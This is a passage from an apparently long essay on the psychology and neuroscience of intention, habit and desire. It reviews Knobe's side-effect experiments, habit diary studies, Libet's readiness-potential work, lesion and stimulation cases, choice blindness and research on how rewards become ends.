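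Malle and Knobe had also concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) decided that this was too hasty. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the programme goes ahead. The second version replaces "harm" with "help". Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of the others said he had helped it intentionally.

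Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he had done that intentionally. Across both experiments, on a scale out of 6, people gave the harmful agent 4.8 for blame and the helpful agent 1.4 for praise on average. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53).

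Researchers have since found the same asymmetry in other languages and populations, and with many other stories. One explanation is that people don't really think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but say so because denying it would sound like excusing him. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank several statements. One was that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Another was that he had harmed it knowingly but not intentionally, and deserved blame. Either statement allowed people to condemn him, yet 66 per cent ranked the first above the second. That counts against the explanation, though a third preferred the second statement.

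The finding bears on the man who pumps poisoned water because someone pays him to. Most people would probably agree with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, against Anscombe, that he poisons the household intentionally, though they need not think that he intends to. *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* (Knobe and Burra, 2006) reports that people judge whether someone has an intention by his state of mind, but judge whether he acted intentionally partly by whether what he did was good or bad. Philosophers may still conclude that people are wrong to use the word this way, and Knobe himself says that ordinary language does not have the final say. But someone who says "he did it intentionally" may be partly blaming him. This matters less for diaries, since most of what people record in them is morally neutral.

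### How much of a week is habit

The most recent large diary study is *How habitual is everyday life?* by Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025). They texted 105 adults in Australia and the UK six times a day for a week, asking what each person was doing at that moment. By the participants' own ratings, habit had started 65 per cent of the behaviours and helped to carry out 88 per cent, and 76 per cent matched the person's intentions.

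Habit can start an action, when a cue leads someone into it without her choosing it over anything else, or help her carry it out, when practice lets her do it without thinking about how. On Monday, Ruth made coffee because she had decided to the night before, but habit helped her grind the beans. On Thursday, habit may have both started the coffee-making and helped her carry it out. In the study, habit started exercise more often than it started other activities, but helped carry it out less often. Someone may go to the gym every Tuesday without thinking about whether to go, and still have to concentrate on the weights.

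The news site Silicon Canals explains that the 88 per cent includes any action that habit made even partly easier. A jogger on an unfamiliar route has to watch for the next turning, but her run counts because she doesn't have to think about moving her legs. Almost everything an adult does would count by this standard, including Ryle's mountaineer crossing the ice, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

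The percentages add up to more than 100 because the same behaviour can be both habitual and intended. If habit started 65 per cent of behaviours and people intended 76 per cent, at least 41 per cent must have been both. *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025), a press release from CQUniversity, where two of the researchers work, puts the actual overlap at 46 per cent. Silicon Canals gives two of the other three combinations, and subtracting the known figures from 100 gives the last.

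| | In line with intention | Not in line with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 17% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | about 7% |

In the table, people had intended about 73 per cent of the behaviours that habit started and about 81 per cent of the rest. Habit and intention are therefore not alternatives, although the press release opens with the claim that habit, "not conscious choice", drives most daily actions. The two often coincide mainly because both are common. The overlap does not show that habits serve intentions especially well, since the intended share was lower for behaviours that habit started.

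Older diary studies by the psychologist Wendy Wood gave a lower figure. Her colleague Asaf Mazar told Forbes that she had found that more than 40 per cent of daily behaviour was habitual. Wood counted behaviours that people repeated almost daily in the same setting, whereas Rebar and colleagues asked how automatic a behaviour felt, so the rise from 40 to 65 per cent does not mean that people have become more habitual. The two measures can disagree. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, which defines habit by regularity, treats going to mass every Christmas Eve as just as habitual as turning off the lights on leaving a room, even though a family may discuss the mass for a week beforehand and people turn off the lights without planning to.

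### Whether people can report their own habits

It is unclear how the people giving these ratings can report that an action happened without their awareness. They may have to infer it, as when a smoker finds a lit cigarette in his hand, cannot remember lighting it, and concludes that he must have lit it automatically.

In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, Gardner and Tang (2013) asked 20 students to say all their thoughts aloud while they filled in a habit questionnaire about snacking, commuting and drinking. They found a problem, such as a misunderstood question or a faulty memory, in 150 of the 1,440 answers. The item about doing something "automatically" caused problems 11 times in 80 answers, while the item about doing it "without thinking" caused a problem only once.

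Participants rated those two phrases in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use the same 3,755 reports as Rebar and colleagues. The low rate of problems suggests that people understand the questions, but they could still be wrong about themselves. The average rating was 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint, so much of what counted as habit may have felt only mildly automatic. People rated their behaviour as slightly more automatic when they were sleepier than usual, though sleepiness accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation. This fits the theory that habit takes over when self-control is low, but sleepy people may just notice less of their own thinking.

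Reports of intention are no more reliable. According to Silicon Canals, the researchers asked participants whether they had "a plan or a goal" to do what they were doing. Ruth could say yes on an ordinary Thursday because she has a general policy of drinking coffee, though Carruthers would object that she was explaining her behaviour after the fact.

A diary cannot settle this disagreement, because it involves no devaluation test. Gardner (2024) notes in *What is habit and how can it be used* that habits that persist against goals are common in animal experiments but do not reliably appear in people's ordinary lives either. Slips do happen, though, and Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) concluded from a reanalysis of data on them that cues activate habitual responses regardless of a person's goals, although the person can also use those responses to pursue a goal. If so, the kitchen prompts Ruth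 to reach for the grinder every morning, and on most mornings she wants to do that.

Wood and colleagues also warn that the opposite view is too easy to defend, because whatever a person does, someone can claim that she was pursuing some goal, perhaps one she did not know about. Skinner's explanations had the same fault, since he could attribute any action to some learning history.

### Whether intentions change behaviour

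Even if people report their intentions accurately, those intentions might not influence what they do. A woman who has run every morning for years will probably say that she intends to run tomorrow, and will probably run, but her habit could explain both. To separate the effect of intention from that of habit, researchers have to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too.

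In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened an intention, then measured what everyone did. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, and raised behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of untreated people, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 per cent.

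A change in intention does seem to lead to a change in behaviour, but a smaller one. The effect was weaker where conditions favoured habit, as we would expect if old routines interfere with new intentions. The experiments are imperfect evidence, because a treatment might change behaviour without working through the intention. A talk that makes people intend to eat less sugar, for instance, may also make sugar seem less appetising. Still, random assignment rules out past behaviour as the cause of both the intention and the action, since both groups should have behaved similarly in the past.

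Some people use an intention to set up something like a habit. They make a plan of the form "If I am in this situation, I will do that," which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called an implementation intention. Ruth could decide on Wednesday, "If I walk into the kitchen in the morning, I will fill the teapot," instead of resolving to drink less coffee. On Thursday, walking into the kitchen might then prompt her to make tea while she is still thinking about her phone call.

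Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an average benefit of 0.65 of a standard deviation. In 2024, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests and found average benefits from 0.27 to 0.66 of a standard deviation, depending on the kind of outcome. The benefit was larger when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

These plans are a problem for the mechanism claim, which treats responding to a cue and repeating what one has learned as parts of the same process. Ruth's plan would link a cue to a response through a single decision, without any rehearsal. She has no doubt had plenty of practice at following her own instructions, as a defender could point out, but that practice doesn't explain why she put the teapot in the plan. She chose it because she believed that making tea would keep her from making coffee. The plans also work better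 for motivated people. This suggests that the response still depends on what they want, which should not be true of a pure habit.

### Giving moods the credit

A study of coffee drinking gives some support to Carruthers's claim that people misread their own habits. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) studied 112 American students who drank coffee. The students said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink it. They then recorded their tiredness and their coffee drinking every two hours for a week. But habit predicted when they drank coffee about as well as tiredness did.

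In a second study, 809 people recalled a happy, sad or neutral memory, which was meant to affect their mood, and then practised pressing keys. The researchers then asked them to help by doing extra trials, and they answered by pressing one of the keys. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, people who had practised the "no" key more than the "yes" key were more likely to refuse than those who had practised both equally. Yet participants tended to attribute their answer to their mood.

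Paying people for accurate explanations did not correct the error, and they made it about others too. An earlier paper, *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, had suggested that people overlook habit because planning takes conscious attention and habit does not. That can't be the whole explanation, since nobody is conscious of another person's planning. People seem to have a general theory that behaviour comes from inner states, which they apply to themselves as well as to others.

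The result is less damaging to Ruth's account of herself than it first appears, because tiredness and mood are not intentions. A student who drinks coffee at ten every day whether or not she is tired may still want it each time, perhaps for the taste, and may stop if her doctor tells her to. The study shows that she is wrong about how much tiredness matters, not that she drinks coffee without an aim. The key-press result is more troubling, because refusing to help is normally a decision. But little depended on the answer, and someone with no strong preference may well press the more familiar key, much as Ruth took the nearer of two identical bags of beans.

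If people generally overestimate how much their inner states cause their behaviour, participants in the diary study may have done so too. In that case, habit could start more than 65 per cent of behaviour, and people could intend less than 76 per cent of it, but nobody has measured the size of any such error.

### Hunger, desire and planning in machines

In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published an analysis of about 2,400 online surveys in which people compared the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Participants considered two characters at a time and judged, for example, which was more able to feel hunger or to make plans.

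The answers fell along two dimensions. The researchers called one experience, which included hunger, pain, fear, pleasure and desire, and the other agency, which included planning, memory, thought and self-control. People rated the robot as having almost no experience but a moderate amount of agency. They were fairly willing to believe that it could plan, but not that it could want anything.

Together with Malle and Knobe's work, this helps explain why many people find it obvious that a machine cannot have intentions. They think acting intentionally requires a desire, and they group desire with hunger and pain, which they don't expect a machine to have. A machine that plans a route across a city would then seem to them to be working out how to get somewhere without wanting to go there.

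More recent surveys have asked mainly about consciousness. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a more than zero probability of having conscious experiences, a low threshold that even an answer of 1 per cent would have met. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed a chatbot to be conscious. Adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or a question that seemed to show curiosity, persuaded them more often than sympathetic language did.

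Kismet could not hold a conversation, so people may be more willing to credit machines with feelings now than they were in 2007. But asking people about consciousness in general doesn't reveal whether they think a chatbot wants anything, or whether they still find it easier to believe that a machine plans than that it gets hungry. Shevlin adds that some users talk about a chatbot's thoughts as they would a fictional character's, without meaning it literally, and that others may not know how literally they mean it.

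These surveys measure what people believe about minds, so they can't establish whether a machine has desires. In the 2007 survey, the characters people thought capable of desire were mostly those they thought capable of hunger. We would expect this when most of the characters with desires are animals or people, so it doesn't show that desire depends on hunger. The participants made one exception to the idea that a mind needs appetites, rating God very low in experience but higher in agency than any other character.

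## Brain recordings, brain injuries and mistaken reports of intention

When someone records her intentions in a diary, her report is the only evidence of what she intended. Neuroscientists can check such reports by recording brain activity before a movement and comparing its timing with when the person says she felt an intention to move. Some have concluded that the feeling comes too late to cause the movement. On this view, Ruth feels that she is about to reach for the kettle because her brain has already started the movement, and she would have reached for it without the feeling.

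### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that the voltage at the scalp slowly becomes more negative for a second or so before a person moves voluntarily, a change they called the readiness potential. Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco, wanted to know whether the intention to move comes before the readiness potential begins. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, reported usable recordings from five students.

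Each student watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, she bent her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. In most sessions the experimenters asked her to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to move. Electrodes on her forearm recorded when the muscle became active. A few seconds later she said where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. She did this 40 times in a series so that the experimenters could average the recordings, because the readiness potential is too faint to measure in a single one.

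In other series the students reported when they had actually moved, or when they had felt a weak pulse on the hand. The experimenters knew the true time of each pulse, so they could estimate how far off a student's clock readings were. On average, students placed the pulse about 50 milliseconds too early.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Brain signal begins, in series where the student had planned some movements | 1,025 ms |
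| Brain signal begins, in most series where she had planned none | 535 ms |
| Student reports wanting to move | 204 ms |
| The same report, corrected for errors with the skin pulse | about 150 ms |
| Student reports actually moving | 86 ms |

Even when the students had planned nothing, the brain signal usually began about 350 milliseconds before they reported wanting to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously. But they thought a person might still consciously veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds, and the students reported urges they had not acted on. The experiment also left open whether people consciously start actions they have thought about beforehand. Haggard and Libet later drew the stronger conclusion that if conscious intention comes after the signal begins, it must be a result of brain activity and cannot be its cause.

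The students' reports have obvious weaknesses. The students reported moving before their muscles had become active. Those who had already reported the times of their movements in a session later reported wanting to move about 50 milliseconds earlier than those who had not. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* found that changing the clock's settings also changes the reported times. But the errors that Libet and colleagues measured are much smaller than the 350-millisecond gap, so misreading the clock probably doesn't explain all of it.

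A more basic objection is that the students timed an urge to bend their wrists at that moment, not their earlier intention to do so. Before the spot began to move, they had agreed to bend their wrists, and they would not have bent them otherwise. In Searle's terms, this agreement was a prior intention, and it came well before the readiness potential. The philosopher Alfred Mele has similarly argued that the early brain activity may belong to an urge, or to the causes of one, rather than to a decision. A late urge also doesn't show that intentions in general have no effect. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran combined, strengthening people's intentions changed what they did over much longer periods.

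### Noise that reaches a threshold

Libet took the onset of the readiness potential to be when the brain begins to produce the movement. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposes that nothing in particular begins then. In its model, x stands for activity in the motor system, and the person moves when x reaches a threshold. In each short interval Δt, x changes by (I − kx)Δt plus a random amount. I is a weak, steady push that comes from the person having agreed to move at some point. The term −kx is a leak, which pulls x down harder the higher it gets.

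Suppose I is 0.1, k is 0.5 per second and the threshold is 0.3. Without the random part, x would rise to 0.2, where the push and the leak balance, and the person would never move. The random part makes x fluctuate around 0.2 until it happens to reach 0.3.

Researchers who line up their recordings at the moment of movement see only the occasions when x has just reached the threshold. Because x drifts, it was probably already fairly high shortly before. Its average is roughly 0.26 one second before the movement and 0.24 two seconds before, if we ignore that x cannot have reached the threshold earlier. The average recording therefore shows a smooth rise towards the movement, although no process began two seconds earlier to produce it.

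Schurger and colleagues chose their model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in 14 people. They then tested a new prediction. While people were waiting to move, they sometimes had to press a button as soon as they heard a click, which came at random times. If x is always drifting, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, the scalp signal over the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third.

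People could not predict the click, so they could not have been preparing for it, though they might by chance have been about to press anyway. The researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when this happened, and left out those trials, which made up about 4 per cent. The fast responses also did not come later in the waiting period, as they would have if people had become readier to move over time.

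Libet and colleagues anticipated this kind of explanation in 1983. They replied that something must still start the drift towards the threshold, so an unconscious trigger would still come first. The newer model needs no trigger, because the same drift can occur at other times without leading to a movement. Schurger and colleagues use the word "decision" only for the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is almost exactly when their participants reported the urge to move. They acknowledge that their results show only that random activity could produce the readiness potential, not that it does. The model removes Libet's reason for thinking that the feeling of an urge comes too late, but it leaves out that feeling and so doesn't show that it causes anything.

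They give the example of someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while she reads the newspaper. She will pick it up sooner or later, because she put it there to drink, but random fluctuations may explain why she reaches for it now and not half a second later. If this is right, such fluctuations determine when Ruth takes a sip, and her intention explains why there is coffee in the cup.

*Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* gives a reason not to attribute everything to noise. Mice learned to pull a lever for water at times of their own choosing. The researchers could predict a pull three to five seconds ahead from activity across the cortex, and they argue that this activity has more structure than random fluctuations would. But a mouse that wants water has a reason to pull the lever, whereas Libet's students had no reason to prefer one moment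 to another. Several seconds of preparation may therefore be normal for the mouse's kind of action but absent from the students'.

### Choices with something at stake

Choosing when to flick a wrist is like choosing between Ruth's two identical bags of beans. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices like these with choices that had consequences. People pressed one of two keys to choose between two charities. In some trials, their choice could bring $1,000 to the charity they preferred. In others, both charities would get the same amount whichever key the person pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered.

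The absence of a readiness potential before important decisions suggests that Libet's result does not extend to them. If the potential were how the brain makes decisions, it should appear before important ones above all. Its absence also fits the accumulator model, since someone who prefers one charity doesn't need random fluctuations to choose it. However, the finding does not show that conscious thought produced the important choices, because an unconscious process that scalp electrodes cannot detect might have come first.

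### Intending through an implant

In most people, an intention to move now and the movement itself happen so close together that it is hard to tell which of them a brain signal goes with. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, separated the two in a 27-year-old man. A spinal injury had paralysed his hands eight years earlier, and surgeons had later implanted 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the right hand. When a computer detected from these electrodes that he intended to close the hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles, which closed the hand. The researchers could turn off the stimulation, which left an intention without a movement, or close the hand themselves when he had not intended to. He reported times from a clock like Libet's.

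When he intended to move but the hand stayed still, the neurons near the electrodes began to fire more strongly, on average, 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention. The researchers put the uncertainty at about 120 milliseconds either way. Itzhak Fried and colleagues had earlier recorded neurons further forward in the brain that changed their firing 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before people reported an intention. The feeling of intending may therefore arise late, when activity reaches the last part of the cortex before the muscles. But this depends on how one measures the activity, because the computer's combined reading of all the electrodes distinguished intended from unintended movements 1,100 milliseconds before the hand closed, about half a second before the man typically reported an intention.

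His reports also depended on what happened afterwards. When the hand closed as he intended, he placed the intention 597 milliseconds before the movement. When the researchers had turned off the stimulation, he placed it 796 milliseconds before the hand would have closed. People seem to judge when they intended something partly by whether they did it. However, these trials came in blocks, so he may have known in advance that his hand would not move.

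Noel and colleagues stress that they studied a single man, who had used the implant for more than five years and may have adapted to it in unusual ways. He judged even his hand movements to have happened about 450 milliseconds earlier than they did. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* reanalysed his data and added healthy volunteers who controlled a device through electrodes on the scalp. But that study was about how far people feel in control of a movement, and a person can feel in control without knowing when she formed the intention.

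### Urges and movements produced by a current

Surgeons sometimes keep a patient awake during a brain operation and apply a weak current to find out what an area does. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes the results in seven patients. Stimulating the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal lobe made them want to move their lips and talk. A stronger current convinced them that they had moved or spoken, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move their mouths and limbs, but they firmly denied having moved.

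The feeling of intending to move is therefore neither necessary for a movement nor enough to produce one. It may still play a part in ordinary movement, just as visitors ring a doorbell by pressing the button even though an electrician can ring it by touching two wires together. The patients also probably did not have intentions in the full sense. If a current makes a woman suddenly want to move her foot for no reason, she has an urge but has not yet decided to do anything.

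According to *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, only four of the patients received stimulation in parietal areas, and one of those four had a tumour near the site, which could have changed how that part of the brain was organised. That study applied magnetic pulses through the skulls of healthy people, and stimulating a parietal area produced no sensation of movement, though it mostly targeted a different spot and used much shorter bursts than the patients received. According to *The Psychologist*, stimulating the supplementary motor area, in the frontal lobe, can also produce an urge to move, so no single place in the brain is responsible for the feeling.

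### Using whatever is there

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with damage to the frontal lobes who picked up and used whatever he put in front of them. Given a glass and a bottle of water, a patient would pour himself a drink. A patient already wearing glasses put on a second pair when Lhermitte offered it, and then a third on top. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour. It comes close to how everyone acts according to the mechanism claim, in which an object appears and the trained response to it follows.

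The patients' explanations of this behavior are harder to interpret. Some of Lhermitte's patients told him that because he had held out the objects, they thought they were supposed to use them. If so, they acted for a reason and were mistaken only about what he wanted. Tim Shallice and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in 1989. They described a patient who picked up and used objects lying on the table while the examiner was giving him unrelated tests. The review *Utilization Behavior* reports that patients typically notice no conflict between what they do and what they intend, and say that they wanted to do it.

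Patients with alien hand syndrome, by contrast, say that one hand makes purposeful-looking movements, such as grasping a nearby object, against their will. In *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome*, McBride, Sumner and colleagues (2013) tested a woman whose right hand behaved like this. She responded faster with that hand when a pictured object suited it than when the object suited her left hand. Objects seem to set off movements in both disorders, even though patients with the other disorder accept the movements as their own. A patient's claim to have wanted to do something is therefore poor evidence of what made him do it.

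Even these patients may not respond to objects entirely automatically. *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup* describes a patient with a degenerative brain disease who made unwanted movements towards a cup when the task was to grasp, but not when it was to point. Turning the cup upside down also weakened the effect. What she meant to do still influenced which cues affected her. The disorder suggests that in healthy people, objects constantly prompt trained responses and the frontal lobes normally suppress the ones that do not fit. The experiments on hurried participants also supported this weaker version of the mechanism claim.

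### Patients who start almost nothing

Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, described three patients who had recovered from a toxic illness of the brain. They had little or no difficulty moving, and their intelligence was normal, but they hardly did anything unless somebody prompted them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, which are structures deep beneath the cortex. Two patients also had repetitive behaviours that resembled compulsions.

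Laplane and Dubois gave the condition its present name in *Auto-Activation Deficit* (2001). External prompting can completely restore normal responses, and patients typically say their mind is empty when nobody is prompting them. In one case from Laplane's group, a man stood with his hands on a lawnmower for about 45 minutes without starting to mow, then moved as soon as his son told him to.

The man still knew how to mow a lawn, and he was holding the lawnmower, the most familiar cue for doing so. If cues were enough to set off trained behaviour, he should have started mowing. A defender of the mechanism claim can say that his son's words were the cue that worked, but must then explain why the lawnmower did not. The case fits Lewin's argument that cues alone do not motivate people.

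The man could also still form intentions. Someone who mows a lawn because his son tells him to is doing it on purpose, and he presumably steers around the flower beds. The man lacked whatever makes a person take up an aim without being told. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* places the fault in a part of the basal ganglia concerned with emotion and motivation, and argues that it should be explained as a failure of feeling rather than thought. If that is correct, a person can keep everything she has learned, including how to carry out a plan, and still form very few intentions because hardly anything attracts her.

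Three patients cannot establish this by themselves. Poisons and strokes seldom damage only one structure. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome Following Bilateral Thalamic and Right Putaminal Stroke*, describe a patient who lost initiative after a stroke but also had trouble controlling thoughts and confabulated, or gave false accounts without intending to deceive. Most people with damage to the basal ganglia keep their initiative. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man* found a marked loss of initiative in 28 per cent of cases with damage to the caudate nucleus and in 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which include the area most affected in Laplane's patients. His patients had damage on both sides of the brain, which may account for some of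 the difference. The condition does seem to last. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* reports that in long-term studies patients' initiative did not significantly recover, and some patients got worse.

### Reasons that people did not have

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, each hemisphere sees only what appears on the opposite side of where the person is looking, and usually only the left can speak. In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient known as P.S., whose left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. They asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need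 a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The half of his brain that was speaking had not seen the snow, so it gave a false reason that fitted what it knew. But the shovel was not a random choice, since it went well with the snow that the other half had seen. The left hand followed the instructions correctly, and the patient was wrong only about why he had chosen the shovel. His mistake does not show that the choice had no aim.

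People with healthy brains make similar mistakes. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had just rejected. People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 per cent of those trials. On many of the others, they went on to explain why they had chosen a face that they had not chosen, and a few mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. (Researchers have tried a similar trick on language models, to see whether a model disowns or accepts a word that they have planted in its output.)

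A liking for earrings cannot have led someone to choose a woman who was not wearing any, so the experiment counts against trusting people's later accounts of why they chose. The stakes were low, though, and people may pay less attention to a photograph than to a flat they are about to rent. The experiment does not refute Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. The participants pointed to one face rather than the other on purpose, and they would have answered correctly if asked at that moment what they were doing.

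In other cases the person is wrong about whether she intended anything. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* mentions that people with Huntington's disease, which causes involuntary jerks, sometimes think these movements are voluntary. They then report an intention they didn't have. We know this because the jerks come whether or not they serve the patient's purposes, not because of anything the patient tells us.

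Ruth might say that she made coffee on Thursday because she was tired, when she was not. She would be mistaken about her reason, like the people holding the wrong photograph, but she could still have been making coffee on purpose. Showing that she had no such aim would take something like a devaluation test. The evidence for her plan on Sunday depends much less on her word, since the beans and the early alarm would show that she had planned to make coffee even if she later misremembered why she had wanted it.

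## Experiments on where desires come from

The patient who stood holding his lawnmower for 45 minutes still knew how to mow, but he had no desire for a mown lawn. Most people want many things, and according to the origin claim they learned to want them. Experiments, most of them on rats, have investigated how much of wanting is learned, like Ruth's liking for coffee, and how much is not, like her thirst.

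### Innate and acquired incentives

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks how outcomes come to have value for the person deciding what to do. He imagines someone in a kitchen who expects to find a chocolate bar in the fridge. The chocolate is worth 10 to her and the open fridge is worth 0, so she opens the fridge only as a means to the chocolate. Learning that there is also chocolate in the cupboard would give her a new means to the same end, and Rigoli wants to know whether learning can also give her a new end.

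Some ends seem to need no learning. Rigoli uses the term "innate incentives" for outcomes that evolution made rewarding or punishing, such as food, water, sexual partners and pain. He adds company and cooperation, because very young children seek them in every culture studied. He includes curiosity with less confidence, because a new toy attracts a child only until she gets used to it, so its value depends on her experience and may count as acquired.

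Even an innate incentive may need some experience before it guides behaviour. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes young rats that went without food for the first time. When food came, they ate much less than they needed, and learned to eat more over later meals. In another study, hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had already eaten while hungry, and thirsty pups behaved the same way with water. Hunger and thirst were innate, but the pups had to learn to connect these states with eating and drinking.

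### How a signal becomes an end

Suppose a rat repeatedly sees a light just before it gets food. The experimenter then gives it a lever that turns on the light but brings no food. The rat keeps pressing the lever, working for a light that meant nothing to it at first. But it may be pressing because it expects food to follow the light, in which case the light is only a means, like the fridge.

Parkinson and colleagues tested this possibility with outcome devaluation. As Rigoli describes the experiment, they paired a light with sugar water, then gave the rats sugar water together with a chemical that made them sick. They gave the rats the lever only after that. Rats that wanted the light for the sake of the sugar water should not have pressed the lever, but these rats did.

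These rats learned to press after the sugar water had lost its appeal, so they can't have been only repeating a trained movement, as a rat may be when it keeps pressing a familiar lever for food that has made it sick. Rigoli proposes that the earlier pairings had given the light a stored value which, like the stored value of a lever press, did not depend on what the food was worth now. On this account, the rats then treated the light as worth having when they decided what to do.

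Robert Rescorla found that a signal that has gained value from food can pass that value on to another signal. He taught animals that a light meant food and then, without giving any food, that a tone meant the light. After he devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. These were automatic responses, so nobody knows whether the animals would have worked to hear the tone. The result for the light also looks different from that of Parkinson and colleagues, whose rats still pressed for a light after the food had lost its value. Rigoli concludes that such a light is partly a means to food and partly an end. This fits both results, but it needs a test that measures both kinds of response in the same animals.

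Rigoli thinks that treating a means as an end can save a great deal of work. A chess player cannot calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so she aims for a nearer goal. Similarly, someone who has found money useful almost everywhere can try to get it without working out each time what she will buy. But she may keep collecting it when she no longer has any use for it.

It is less clear that this kind of learning can produce an end as abstract as respecting tradition. Rigoli suggests that a woman whose family praised her for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents might come to value each of these, and then infer a general end behind them. He says nobody has tested this. The brain evidence doesn't help much either. In *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses between abstract desirability and food*, Chen and Wang (2026)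 found no reliable overlap between brain responses to judging what is desirable in general and to judging food, but they scanned only ten people.

### Ends taken over from other people

In 1961 Albert Bandura and colleagues let children watch an adult attack a doll. Nobody rewarded or punished the adult. Children who had watched were later more likely to attack the doll than children who had not. They may have copied the movements automatically, or imitated the adult to feel close to him. Rigoli argues that neither explanation covers a child who is alone and pursues the adult's goal without copying his exact actions. He thinks children sometimes infer what another person wants and begin to want it themselves, which he calls imitative incentive learning.

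Most of the evidence allows other explanations. In one study, reading about someone who was trying to make money led people to pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money. The story seems to have reminded them of an end they already had rather than given them a new one. In another study, people choosing between symbols that could earn them money were drawn to those they had seen someone else choose. They may have thought the other person knew which symbol paid better, in which case they were learning about a means of earning money.

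Rigoli's best evidence comes from children aged three to five. At first, giving them a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. It did after they saw other children receive discs, without seeing what those children did to earn them. The experimenters had never paired the discs with sweets or praise, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to want the discs for their own sake. That is plausible, but a four-year-old who sees adults handing things to other children may assume the things are useful, or may not want to be left out. Nobody has tested the discs the way Parkinson and colleagues tested the light.

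Tracing a desire to its source is even harder outside the laboratory. Rigoli gives the example of John, who wants to start playing basketball. John may want this because people praised him for playing in the past or because his friends all want to play, and Rigoli thinks we probably could not find out which.

### Hungry rats and rats that needed salt

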